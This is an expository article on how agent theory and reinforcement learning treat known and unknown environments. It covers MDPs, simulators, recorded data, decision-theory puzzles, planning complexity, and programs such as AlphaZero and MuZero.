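# Known and Unknown Environments in the Theory of Agents

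## What does it mean for an environment to be known?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a person. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on. The environment is known if the agent starts with the rule by which actions lead to results, and unknown if the agent must infer at least part of that rule from experience.

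Researchers who study the foundations of agency ask what rational choice is and how an ideal agent would reason, and they often assume that the agent has a complete description of its world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the agent is usually told very little about its world. To tell whether a theorem or puzzle from one field carries over to the other, we need to be careful about what the agent knows.

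### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history of observations, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

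Most of the mathematics uses the Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, whatever happened earlier. The doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP by six items, M = (S, A, P, R, H, d₁). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state. H is the number of steps in an episode, and d₁ gives the probability of each starting state. When an agent runs with no fixed end, authors usually replace H with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

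The textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives a small example with six states in three rows of two: s0 and s1 at the bottom, s2 and s3 in the middle, and s4 and s5 at the top. Moving left from s4 gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to s0, so the agent should make that trip as often as it can. The short way up passes through s2, which has a cliff on its left, and moving left there gives a reward of −100. The agent can climb carefully, which always works below the top row and gives a reward of −1, or riskily, which has no penalty of its own but moves the agent up with probability 0.8, left with probability 0.1 and right with probability 0.1. At s2 the risky climb therefore has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0 = −10, compared with −1 for the careful climb.

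An agent that has P and R can do this calculation before it moves. The textbook's learner starts with only the names of the six states and the four actions, and it learns that the cliff is there when it goes over the edge.

Doing the sum in advance is a simple example of planning, which means working out what to do from a description of the environment, without acting in it. Exploration is acting partly to learn how the environment works, as when the learner tries the risky climb to see what happens. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment and acted optimally from the start. Each of the learner's falls adds to its regret, and many theoretical results bound how small regret can be. A prior is the probabilities an agent assigns to possible environments before observing anything.

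### Three distinctions that are easy to run together

Whether an environment is known depends on the agent as well as on the environment. The rules of chess are the same for everyone, but a grandmaster knows them and somebody who has never seen a board does not. Whether an environment is known is a separate question from whether it is deterministic or fully observed. An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and stochastic if the result depends partly on chance. A gambler who knows that a die is fair knows the die's rule completely but still cannot predict the next roll, so an environment can be both known and stochastic. An environment is fully observed if the agent sees the whole state, and partially observed if the agent sees only some of it or gets a noisy reading.

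Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls what the agent knows "entirely orthogonal" to what it sees. An environment can be known or unknown, fully or partially observable, and deterministic or nondeterministic, and there are everyday examples of every combination. In solitaire, the player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards. Someone opening a computer program for the first time doesn't know what each click will do, even though the program responds to each one in a fixed way.

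| Rule | Results of actions | State | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Deterministic | In full view | A Sudoku puzzle |
| Known | Deterministic | Partly hidden | Solitaire, after the shuffle |
| Known | Stochastic | In full view | Bets on a fair roulette wheel |
| Known | Stochastic | Partly hidden | Upkeep of a machine with a published failure rate and wear that no gauge shows |
| Unknown | Deterministic | In full view | A new video game with the whole board on screen |
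| Unknown | Deterministic | Partly hidden | An unfamiliar computer program with hidden settings |
| Unknown | Stochastic | In full view | A row of slot machines with unpublished odds |
| Unknown | Stochastic | Partly hidden | Lessons with a new pupil |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. Solitaire counts as deterministic because the shuffle fixes the order of the cards, so turning over the top one can have only one result. *Environments & Agents* (Jechle, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, classes Minesweeper as stochastic because many games end in a guess between two squares, but it seems better to call the game deterministic and partially observed, since the mines do not move once the board is laid out and a player who could see under the squares would never have to guess. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the general principle that, in a partially observed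 world, one can model a stochastic system as a deterministic one whose results depend on features the agent cannot see. The choice has some practical importance because a hidden card stays where it is, so a glimpse of it helps later in the game, while seeing one roll of a fair die does not help predict the next.

An unknown rule can also be treated as a hidden state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes video games that generate a new level for each episode. We can say equally well that the player faces an unknown environment each time, or that the player faces a single known environment in which the current level is hidden. In the standard partially observed problem, the agent knows the rule but cannot see the state, whereas in Murphy's redescription it sees the state but not the rule's parameters. Mathematically, both are the same kind of problem. However, the redescription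 requires a prior over the possible rules, and Bayesian planning studies what an agent can do once it has one.

### Degrees of knowledge

Several cases lie between full knowledge of the environment and none. They differ in what the agent can find out before it commits to an action.

An agent knows its environment most fully when it has the rule in readable form, as equations, a table of probabilities or source code. It can then compute the exact probability of an event that has never happened, compare policies without running any of them, and prove that some outcome is impossible. A readable rule can still be hard to work with. In lecture slides on planning, Kang gives the example of several dice. A short program can roll them and return the sum, but listing every possible sum with its probability takes more work and invites more mistakes.

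Given a state and an action, a simulator returns one sample of the next state and reward, but not the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The agent can estimate those probabilities by repeating the query, but only approximately, and it may miss rare events. If an action leads to disaster one time in a million, an agent that has the environment's equations can read that probability directly from them, while an agent with a simulator needs about a million queries to see a single case. A simulator does let the agent return to an earlier state, so it can try the same action there a hundred times, or try every action in turn, without lasting consequences.

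Researchers distinguish global simulators, also called generative models, which accept any state and action, from weaker local simulators, which can return only to states the agent has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that local simulators are often more practical because the agent may not know which states exist in a very large environment, whereas saving a simulator's current state and reloading it later is simple. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and its successors use local simulator access during both training and play.

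The ability to go back can provably reduce the number of samples an agent needs. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that must find a policy close to the best in a given class. It measures the class by its "spanning capacity", the largest number of state–action pairs that the class can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. With either kind of simulator, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in line with the spanning capacity. Without resets, there is a class of policies for which it grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

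Forms of access cannot all be ranked on a single scale, though. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a local simulator with a different kind of help, a supply of starting states spread widely over the environment. It proves that an agent with both can learn efficiently in certain environments where a few underlying states produce a vast number of possible observations. An agent with only one of them can fail there.

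An agent with no simulator may still have a prior. Suppose it knows that a slot machine pays out either one time in ten or nine times in ten, and considers both equally likely. A single win shifts the odds to nine to one in favour of the higher rate. The agent can work this out before it plays, so it can judge whether the information is worth the price of a coin. It cannot find out which rate the machine has without playing. An agent without a prior learns from the same win only that the machine sometimes pays out.

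Recorded data are a log of someone else's experience: states, actions, rewards and the states that followed. An agent can learn a lot from a log before it acts, and at no risk, but it cannot test actions that the log does not cover. Theorists measure how poorly a log covers a policy with the "concentrability coefficient", the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the policy would reach a state to how often that state appears in the data. If a policy would pass through some state in half of its episodes and that state appears in one record out of a thousand, the coefficient is at least 500, and the log is a poor guide to that policy. Patient records have the same limitation. Doctors do not prescribe drugs at random, so the records alone cannot establish what a drug does. *Agent Design Space* cites this as the reason drug companies spend billions on randomised trials.

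The standard reinforcement learner learns from live experience. It runs a policy from the starting state, sees what follows, and begins again. Unlike an agent confined to recorded data, it can try actions that the data doesn't contain, but it must act to learn anything, and it bears the consequences. It also has to return to a distant state each time it wants to observe it again. In this literature, "unknown" nearly always means unknown within a given framework. The agent usually knows what actions it has, and it often knows what the possible states are and that the environment is an MDP.

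### What the designer knows and what the agent knows

The person who builds an agent may know much more about the environment than the agent does. *Designing Agents*, from the same textbook as the cliff example, describes a factory robot that paints car parts. Its designers may have studied the factory in great detail, but the robot only detects that a part is in position and runs through fixed motions. If a different part arrived, the robot would paint it the same way. A flexible agent in a complicated environment, by contrast, can come to know its own situation far better than its designer does.

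To prove that an agent will reach its goal or stay out of danger, a designer generally needs a model of the agent and of the environment, but the agent itself may have neither. A proof that assumes a fully described environment may therefore be about an agent that lacks that description.

The gap is widest in training environments. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* includes a game on a grid of 25 squares, where prizes appear in the corners and monsters damage the player. A damaged player loses 10 points at each further attack until it visits a repair station. The game's author can state all the rules in a paragraph. The learner gets 250 numbered states (25 squares, damaged or not, and five possibilities for the prize), four actions and a stream of rewards. It has no concept of damage, so visits to the repair station look useless to it until it has learned from losses that some states are worse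 than others. Even for the author, knowing the rules is not enough to know how to play well. According to the textbook, a good controller for the game is surprisingly hard to write by hand.

Current work on language models repeats the pattern on a larger scale. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) surveys the artificial environments in which developers train and test agents built on these models, since practice in the real world is often too costly or dangerous. Many of these environments are ordinary code, which the developer can read but the agent usually cannot. Others are neural networks that generate the next observation. The developer can run such a network as often as needed but has no short, readable rule to consult, and so is in much the same position as an agent with a simulator.

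Designers also withhold much of what they could share with the learner. Most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, which could let the learner return to earlier states. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* observes that almost all research on algorithms ignores this possibility and lets the learner see only complete runs from the start. In many experiments, the environment is therefore unknown because the experimenter chose to treat it that way.

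## Why does agent theory start from a known world and reinforcement learning from an unknown one?

Researchers who treat an environment as known usually want to find out what a good choice is, while those who treat it as unknown usually want to build something that learns to choose well without a description of its world. Each assumption removes a difficulty that would hinder this work, though both fields have important exceptions.

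### Why agent theorists describe the whole world

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) look for a formal definition of a good decision. They want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and returns the best action available to that agent. The obvious candidate is to list the available actions, calculate the expected utility of each, and pick the action with the highest, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. But calculating those utilities requires working out what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not in fact take.

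The difficulty of evaluating actions an agent won't take is easiest to see with a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take exactly one action, and a complete description of the world already implies which one. Every other "available" action contradicts that description, so it is unclear what a decision procedure should compute for it. Someone working with an ordinary MDP would hardly notice this difficulty, since P(s′ | s, a) gives a distribution over next states for every action, whether or not the agent ever takes it.

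Adding chance makes the calculation possible, but the result can still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. If the agent judges actions by what usually accompanies them, the best action looks bad because it is associated with a damaged agent that needs a reset.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a world in which an agent only has to take the larger of two sums of money, yet some sensible-looking formal agents take the smaller. The case interests Demski and Garrabrant because the confusion remains even though "everything about the world is known", not because they worry that future machines will get stuck predicting their own actions. If the agent were also ignorant of its world, a theorist could blame the failure on that ignorance.

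Soares and Fallenstein use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, to answer the frequent objection that reality is noisy and that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves, as some of these puzzles require. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the opponent matches the agent's choice 90% of the time. Agents who cooperate then average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and agents who defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Many decision theorists reject this calculation because the agent's choice does not cause the opponent's. They reject it for exact copies too, so the dispute does not depend on perfect prediction.

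### Procedures that nobody could run

No computer could run the procedure that Soares and Fallenstein want. They think it would be valuable anyway, because someone who cannot define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to write heuristics that look for it in practice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a programmer who complains that an abstract model takes too much computation to run. They side with a theorist who replies that the model is meant to explain something that programs using less computation will also have to deal with.

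*Ideal agent*, from the notes of the agent foundations research group Dovetail, compares computable agents to the rational numbers below π. There is no largest such number, and there may likewise be no best computable agent, because for each one there may be another that does slightly better. An uncomputable ideal can still serve as the limit against which to compare computable agents.

This defence works only if realistic agents do roughly what the ideal agent does, with less precision. Demski and Garrabrant point out that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it unlike what it is meant to explain. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal learner, which is much larger than any environment it considers. An agent that is part of its world must be smaller than that world, so it faces problems that AIXI does not have, even in approximate form.

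The interest in ideals comes partly from concern about the safety of advanced AI. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair of Dovetail argues that theory is especially important in AI because researchers may get only one chance to build a powerful system safely. Soares and Fallenstein argue that good performance in tests is not enough, and cite an algorithm that Bird and Layzell ran in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced one on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the motherboard's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The case supports their point about tests, but it also counts against relying on described worlds. A designer who knew every rule of the simulated board could still have failed to foresee the radio, because the simulation included no nearby computers.

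### What decision theory inherited

The practice of stating consequences in advance is much older than computers. Soares and Fallenstein trace decision theory back to Pascal and Bernoulli, who both analysed gambles. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form. They treated an option as a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

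Suppose an agent can have £40 for certain or a 50% chance of £100. If its utility is the amount of money, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the certain £40 has a utility of 40, so it gambles. If its utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the certain £40 has a utility of about 6.3, so it takes the £40. The agent already knows the payoffs and probabilities, so its choice depends only on what it values. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from the agent's choices instead of stating them, but Savage's agent still knows what each option would lead to in each possible state of the world.

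Dovetail notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only a collection of independent choices, not behaviour over time. Exploration therefore has no natural place in it, because exploring makes sense when the result of one choice can improve the next.

Agent theory and reinforcement learning both rely on expected utility. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a theorem by Bowling and co-authors that a reward function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth condition about time. The two fields therefore share much the same account of goals, but reinforcement learning dropped the assumption that somebody has already listed the consequences.

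### Leaving learning to others

Some agent theorists deliberately set learning aside. Dovetail's ideal agent does not have to learn its world model in any particular way. A companion note, *World model*, gives two reasons: most theory in the history of AI has already been about learning, and the group expects to get many of the results it wants by assuming that the agent has a reasonable model, whether it started with one or acquired one by some unspecified process.

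This division of labour makes sense if the results do not depend on how the agent got its model. The same note gives some reason to doubt that. An agent would typically start without an accurate model, and limited data and computing time restrict which models it could learn. A theorem that assumes an exact model may therefore not apply to any agent that had to learn its model. Researchers have to check whether each result still holds when the model is only approximately correct.

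### Why reinforcement learning starts from ignorance

Reinforcement learning comes partly from animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The principle requires no description of the animal's world, and it can be applied to machines too. In the early 1960s Donald Michie made a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with beads of different colours for the possible moves. He drew a bead to choose each move, and after the game he added beads to the boxes used or took some away, depending on the result.

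The other main source is control engineering, which deals with keeping a machine or an industrial process on course. Engineers who have a system's equations can calculate a controller from them. Without the equations, they can estimate a model from measurements and calculate a controller from that, or skip the model and adjust the controller according to how well it performs. Some founders of reinforcement learning presented it to engineers as a method of this last kind.

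Researchers still define reinforcement learning partly by its unknown environment. Precup (2022), in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, describes it as learning by interaction with a "stochastic, unknown environment". Abel and colleagues quote the field's standard textbook, which presents reinforcement learning as valuable because it addresses "the whole problem of a goal-directed agent interacting with an uncertain environment". This emphasis reflects a complaint that planning research often leaves open where a planner would get its model, a question that Dovetail deliberately leaves open too.

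Noughts and crosses shows why the missing information matters even when the rules are simple. Suppose the opponent sometimes makes mistakes. The classical game-theoretic player assumes perfect opposition, so it avoids every position from which it could lose, including those where this opponent always blunders. A planner could calculate the best replies to this opponent, but it would need the probability of each move the opponent might make in each position, and nobody has those probabilities. A learner can estimate them by playing, or can learn which positions tend to lead to wins without estimating them.

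### Exceptions in both fields

The fields differ in what they typically assume. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, assumes a known environment because it computes the best policy for a Markov decision process from its transition probabilities P and reward function R. But it is central to reinforcement learning, because many learning algorithms use experience to estimate the quantities that dynamic programming calculates from the model.

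Some of reinforcement learning's most famous successes have also come in known environments. Precup defines reinforcement learning by its unknown environment, then immediately gives Go as an example of what it can do. The rules of Go are public and deterministic, but the game has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to work through. A program therefore learns from simulated games what it could in principle have calculated.

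Agent theorists often start from an unknown world. Demski and Garrabrant open with the problem of designing a system that must learn for itself many things its designers do not know. Their imaginary video-game player, Alexei, can be unsure which game he is playing, but he can work out every consequence of any game he considers. AIXI, from work on universal artificial intelligence, starts with a prior over all computable environments and learns which one it is in. Altair hopes to prove that any process that succeeds across a wide range of worlds must build a model of which world it is in. That conjecture would make little sense for an agent that knew its world's rule from the start.

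### Kosoy's case for starting with learning

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, thinks the theory of agents should begin with an agent that does not know its environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans. An agent that has to build a model starts without one, so on this view a theory that skips learning leaves out part of intelligence.

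Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. For example, a gambler facing a slot machine with an unknown payout rate has learned that the machine is generous once they play as well as someone who knew. By this definition, an agent learns which of several environments it is in when its behaviour converges to the best behaviour for that environment. We can use theorems about this convergence to determine which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. Neither question arises for an agent that already has a full description of its environment.

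Kosoy notes that if designers expect an AI system to learn human values, they need to know whether it will have enough information to do so in a reasonable time. A proof that the system would act well if it knew those values does not show whether it can learn them in that time.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also asks for a performance guarantee in each environment in a broad class, because an agent can do well on average across the universes it considers possible and still do badly in the one that exists. Kosoy sees a hint in human history that something like this is possible. Evolution selected people for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Evolution may have equipped people with assumptions that suit our universe, in which case their success tells us little about how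 they would do in a different one.

Such guarantees are also hard to obtain, because some mistakes are irreversible and the true environment may not be among those the agent considers. Kosoy sees these obstacles as reasons to improve the theory of learning, while someone more sympathetic to Dovetail's approach could see them as reasons to make progress elsewhere first. The disagreement is about whether one can understand how an agent uses a model without understanding how it got one. That seems possible for a question such as what "could have" means in a deterministic world, but much less likely for questions about caution or curiosity, since an agent that already knows everything relevant has no reason to give up anything for more information.

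### What data can hide

One risk of starting from an unknown environment is that experience can produce reasonable behaviour without anyone having understood the problem. If an agent cannot evaluate actions it never takes, a common remedy is to force it to take each action occasionally, at random, so that it learns from the results what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this often works, provided that the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore.

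They also give a case where learning from random experiments fails. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a one-off theft worth punishing. The agent's data would then show that stealing is profitable. But if the agent had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that and not hire it. More data of the same kind would not help, because the experiments measure the effect of rare, unpredictable thefts, and the agent needs to know the effect of having a policy of stealing.

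The example shows that "what would happen if the agent did this?" can have more than one meaning, and that a learning algorithm may use one without its designer noticing. In a fully described world, the theorist has to choose a meaning before calculating anything. The example does not show that random exploration is a poor method in general, because it depends on an unusually perceptive interviewer.

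### A detailed environment and a sketchy agent

Abel and colleagues make a related complaint about their own field, reinforcement learning. They observe that it has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, with many well-studied variants, but no standard model of an agent. They argue that a popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, does not fill this gap because it is only one example of what could go on inside an agent, whereas the MDP covers a broad family of problems. Without a general model of an agent, researchers struggle to define the difference between agents that use a model of the environment and agents that do not, or to study where an agent ends and its environment begins.

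In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know its environment, but the theorist usually specifies the kind of environment in detail and proves results about any learner placed in it. Agent theorists often specify the agent in detail instead. In the choice between two sums of money, for example, the environment is a program of a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the agent.

Abel and colleagues recommend developing a standard model of an agent and looking for general laws that govern agents, if any exist. They also object to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. This view follows naturally from the MDP, since every MDP has an optimal policy that a learner can aim for. The learner's goal is then to reach the policy that an agent with full knowledge could have followed from the start. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that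 adapt indefinitely, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to judge them. Regret, for example, may not make sense as a measure when there is no final solution to find.

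## What is left to solve when the environment is known?

An agent that knows its environment could follow the best policy from its first step, but it still has to work out which policy that is. If the environment is also deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, it has no reason to explore and doesn't even need to observe the states it reaches. Finding the best policy can still take so much computation that agents end up learning from experience in environments whose rules they already know.

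### A fixed list of actions

Suppose an agent knows that its environment starts in state s₀ and that action a in state s always leads to state f(s, a). For any policy that doesn't choose at random, the agent can work out every action in advance. It knows what it will observe first, so it knows the policy's first action, a₀. That action leads to s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), which determines the next observation and therefore the next action, a₁, and so on. If the agent then follows this list of actions without observing anything, it passes through the same states and collects the same rewards. If a policy sometimes chooses at random, its expected reward is an average over several such lists, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. The best fixed list therefore does as well as the best policy.

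The argument also covers an agent that sees only part of the state, because the agent can calculate the rest. LaValle (2020) relies on the same step in *Defining a Feedback Plan*, where a starting state and a rule that picks an action in each state determine the whole history, as long as future states are predictable. Control engineers call a fixed list of actions an "open-loop" policy and one that responds to observations a "closed-loop" policy. The lecture notes *DP Slides* state that "in deterministic problems open loop is as good as closed loop". Exploration is worthless for the same reason, since the agent can already predict every observation and would learn nothing from taking a less rewarding route.

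When the environment involves chance, an agent that knows its rules completely can still earn more by observing outcomes than by following a fixed list of actions. Suppose a fair coin lands and the agent earns 1 if it names the side that is showing. An agent that looks at the coin first always earns 1. An agent that follows a fixed list chose its answer before the toss, so it earns 0.5 on average. Looking therefore raises average earnings by 0.5 per toss, even though the agent has nothing to learn about how the coin works.

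*DP Slides* illustrates the value of information with a two-game chess match. In each game, the player can play timidly, which leads to a draw or a loss, or boldly, which leads to a win or a loss. Suppose timid play draws 90% of the time, bold play wins 45% of the time, and a level match goes to a deciding game that the player has to play boldly. A player who chooses the style of both games in advance wins the match with probability at most about 0.425. A player who starts boldly, then plays timidly if ahead and boldly if behind, wins with probability 0.45 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45) + 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.537. Using the score to choose the second style makes the player a slight favourite to win the match, despite being more likely to lose than win any single game.

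The result about fixed lists holds only with an exact rule and a known start. Solitaire is deterministic once the cards are shuffled, but the player doesn't know their order and would do badly by ignoring them. A robot with a slightly wrong model of its own wheels will drift further from its planned route with every turn. LaValle's *Motivation* holds that most problems in the physical world need some feedback. Engineers often compromise by planning a list of actions as if nothing could go wrong, carrying out the first, looking at the result, and planning again.

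### The best loop

In a task that never ends, the goal is to maximize the agent's long-run average reward per step. If the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, the agent can achieve this by going to the reachable loop with the highest average reward per step and repeating it forever.

Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, treat a deterministic environment as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. Any long walk through the graph breaks up into simple cycles, which are loops that visit no state twice, plus a leftover stretch that also repeats no state. Apart from that stretch, the walk's average reward is a weighted average of its cycles' average rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best cycle. The leftover stretch and the path to the best cycle both have limited length, so their effect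 on the average reward shrinks as the walk gets longer.

For example, suppose that in state A an agent can stay and earn 1, or move to state B and earn 0. The only move from B leads back to A and earns 3. Staying at A earns 1 per step, while going back and forth earns an average of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. An agent that alternates between staying once and making the round trip earns (1 + 0 + 3)/3 ≈ 1.33 per step. An agent that compared only the next rewards would never leave A.

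Impatience can also make staying the right choice. With a discount factor γ, staying at A forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the round trips are worth 3γ/(1 − γ²), so the round trips are better only if γ is greater than one half.

Value iteration is a standard way to find the best loop. It calculates the most the agent can earn from each state in one step, then two, then three, using each answer to calculate the next. From A, the totals for one to five steps are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The agent should stay if only one step is left, but with two or more left, the round trip is at least as good.

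In *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs*, Madani (2013) proves that value iteration settles on a best loop after a number of rounds that grows at most with the square of the number of states. In stochastic environments, the number of rounds can also grow with the size of the rewards and other numbers in the problem. States outside the best loop can still take much longer to settle on their best action, even in deterministic environments. Other methods avoid this delay. In *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, Post and Ye (2012) prove that the simplex method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, solves these problems in a number of steps that depends only on the number of states and actions, whatever the discount factor.

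### How hard planning is

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies the complexity of finding the best policy in a known MDP and in several variants.

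| What the agent faces | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic environment, state in full view | Very fast in parallel | Many processors can share the work and finish far sooner |
| Stochastic environment, state in full view | P-complete | Polynomial time, but extra processors most likely help little |
| Stochastic environment, no observations | NP-complete | Most likely no polynomial-time method exists |
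| Stochastic environment, state partly hidden | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial-time method is even less likely |

Parallel computing works well in the deterministic case because good routes can be joined end to end. If the agent knows the best way to get from each state to every other in exactly 10 steps, it can find the best 20-step routes by trying every halfway point, and separate processors can try them at the same time. Starting from single steps, ten doublings give the best 1,024-step routes. In a stochastic environment the agent can't count on arriving at a chosen halfway point, so routes can't be joined in the same way.

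In a stochastic environment, a fixed list of actions for an agent without observations is most likely much harder to find than a policy that covers every state, even though the list looks simpler. An agent that sees the state can work out the best action for each state separately, but one that doesn't has to choose a single action that suits all the states it might be in, so every choice affects the others.

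Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that when part of the state is hidden, probably no program of manageable size and speed can carry out the best policy, even if its designers had unlimited time to compute beforehand. An agent that treats an unknown rule as a hidden state faces the same difficulty.

### Short descriptions of very large worlds

These results measure difficulty relative to the size of a description that lists every state. For most interesting problems, such a list would be too long to write, so people use a much shorter description. In classical planning, a branch of AI, a programmer describes the world with facts that are either true or false, such as "the crate is on the truck", and with actions that require some facts to hold and change others. Thirty such facts allow about a billion states, and 300 allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. An algorithm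 whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is then too slow to use. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, for problems described this way, just deciding whether a plan can reach the goal is PSPACE-complete, even though the result of every action is certain.

*Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) illustrates planning in a known environment with a scheduling example. A machine must perform four operations, A, B, C and D, with A before B and C before D. Each switch from one operation to another has a known cost. Dynamic programming works backwards, first finding the cheapest way to finish when two operations remain, then using those answers to solve for three, and then for all four. After C and A, for instance, the cheapest ending is B then D, at a cost of 3. Starting with C costs 3 and moving on to A costs 4, so the order CABD costs 10, and no other order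 is cheaper.

Four operations have only six possible orders, so trying them all would be just as easy. Ten such pairs have about 2.4 quadrillion orders, but dynamic programming needs to consider fewer than 600,000 states, because it records only which operations are done and which came last. However, the number of states roughly triples with each additional pair. A problem with 50 pairs can still be written out on a few sheets of paper, but it has more than 10²³ states.

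Sometimes the plan is too long to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 64 discs takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 18 quintillion, but a short program can generate them one by one. A fixed list of moves does as well as the best policy, but the policy may be much shorter.

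The complexity results above depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions, which is why they are qualified with "most likely". The abstract of *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports a proof, without such assumptions, that for some very succinct descriptions no algorithm can compute the best policy in polynomial time.

### Why agents learn games whose rules they have

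A program that knows the rules of Go could in principle calculate the best move against every possible reply, but the game has far too many positions, so in practice it has to estimate. Exact dynamic programming requires the best achievable result from every state. In the usual approach, as Bertsekas describes it, the program replaces those values with estimates and plans a few steps ahead as if the estimates were correct. Bertsekas considers constructing good approximations a central concern of reinforcement learning.

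*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of this kind, AlphaZero. It starts with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and no other knowledge of the game. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. A search then uses the rules to try out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has seldom tried. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and v closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

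AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from the same group. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million or so, but training had condensed the results of earlier calculation into its network. However, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, and each game needed its own training run.

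AlphaZero does explore, and its designers added random noise to the move probabilities to make sure of it. The program already has the rules, so exploring reveals only their consequences. This uses computing time but doesn't require losing games to a real opponent.

Two years later, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested how much AlphaZero had gained from being given the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Their new program, MuZero, replaced all of this with a neural network. One part of the network turns the program's observations into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and reward for a given move, and a third suggests moves and estimates the final result. MuZero searches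 through these internal states, which need not resemble board positions.

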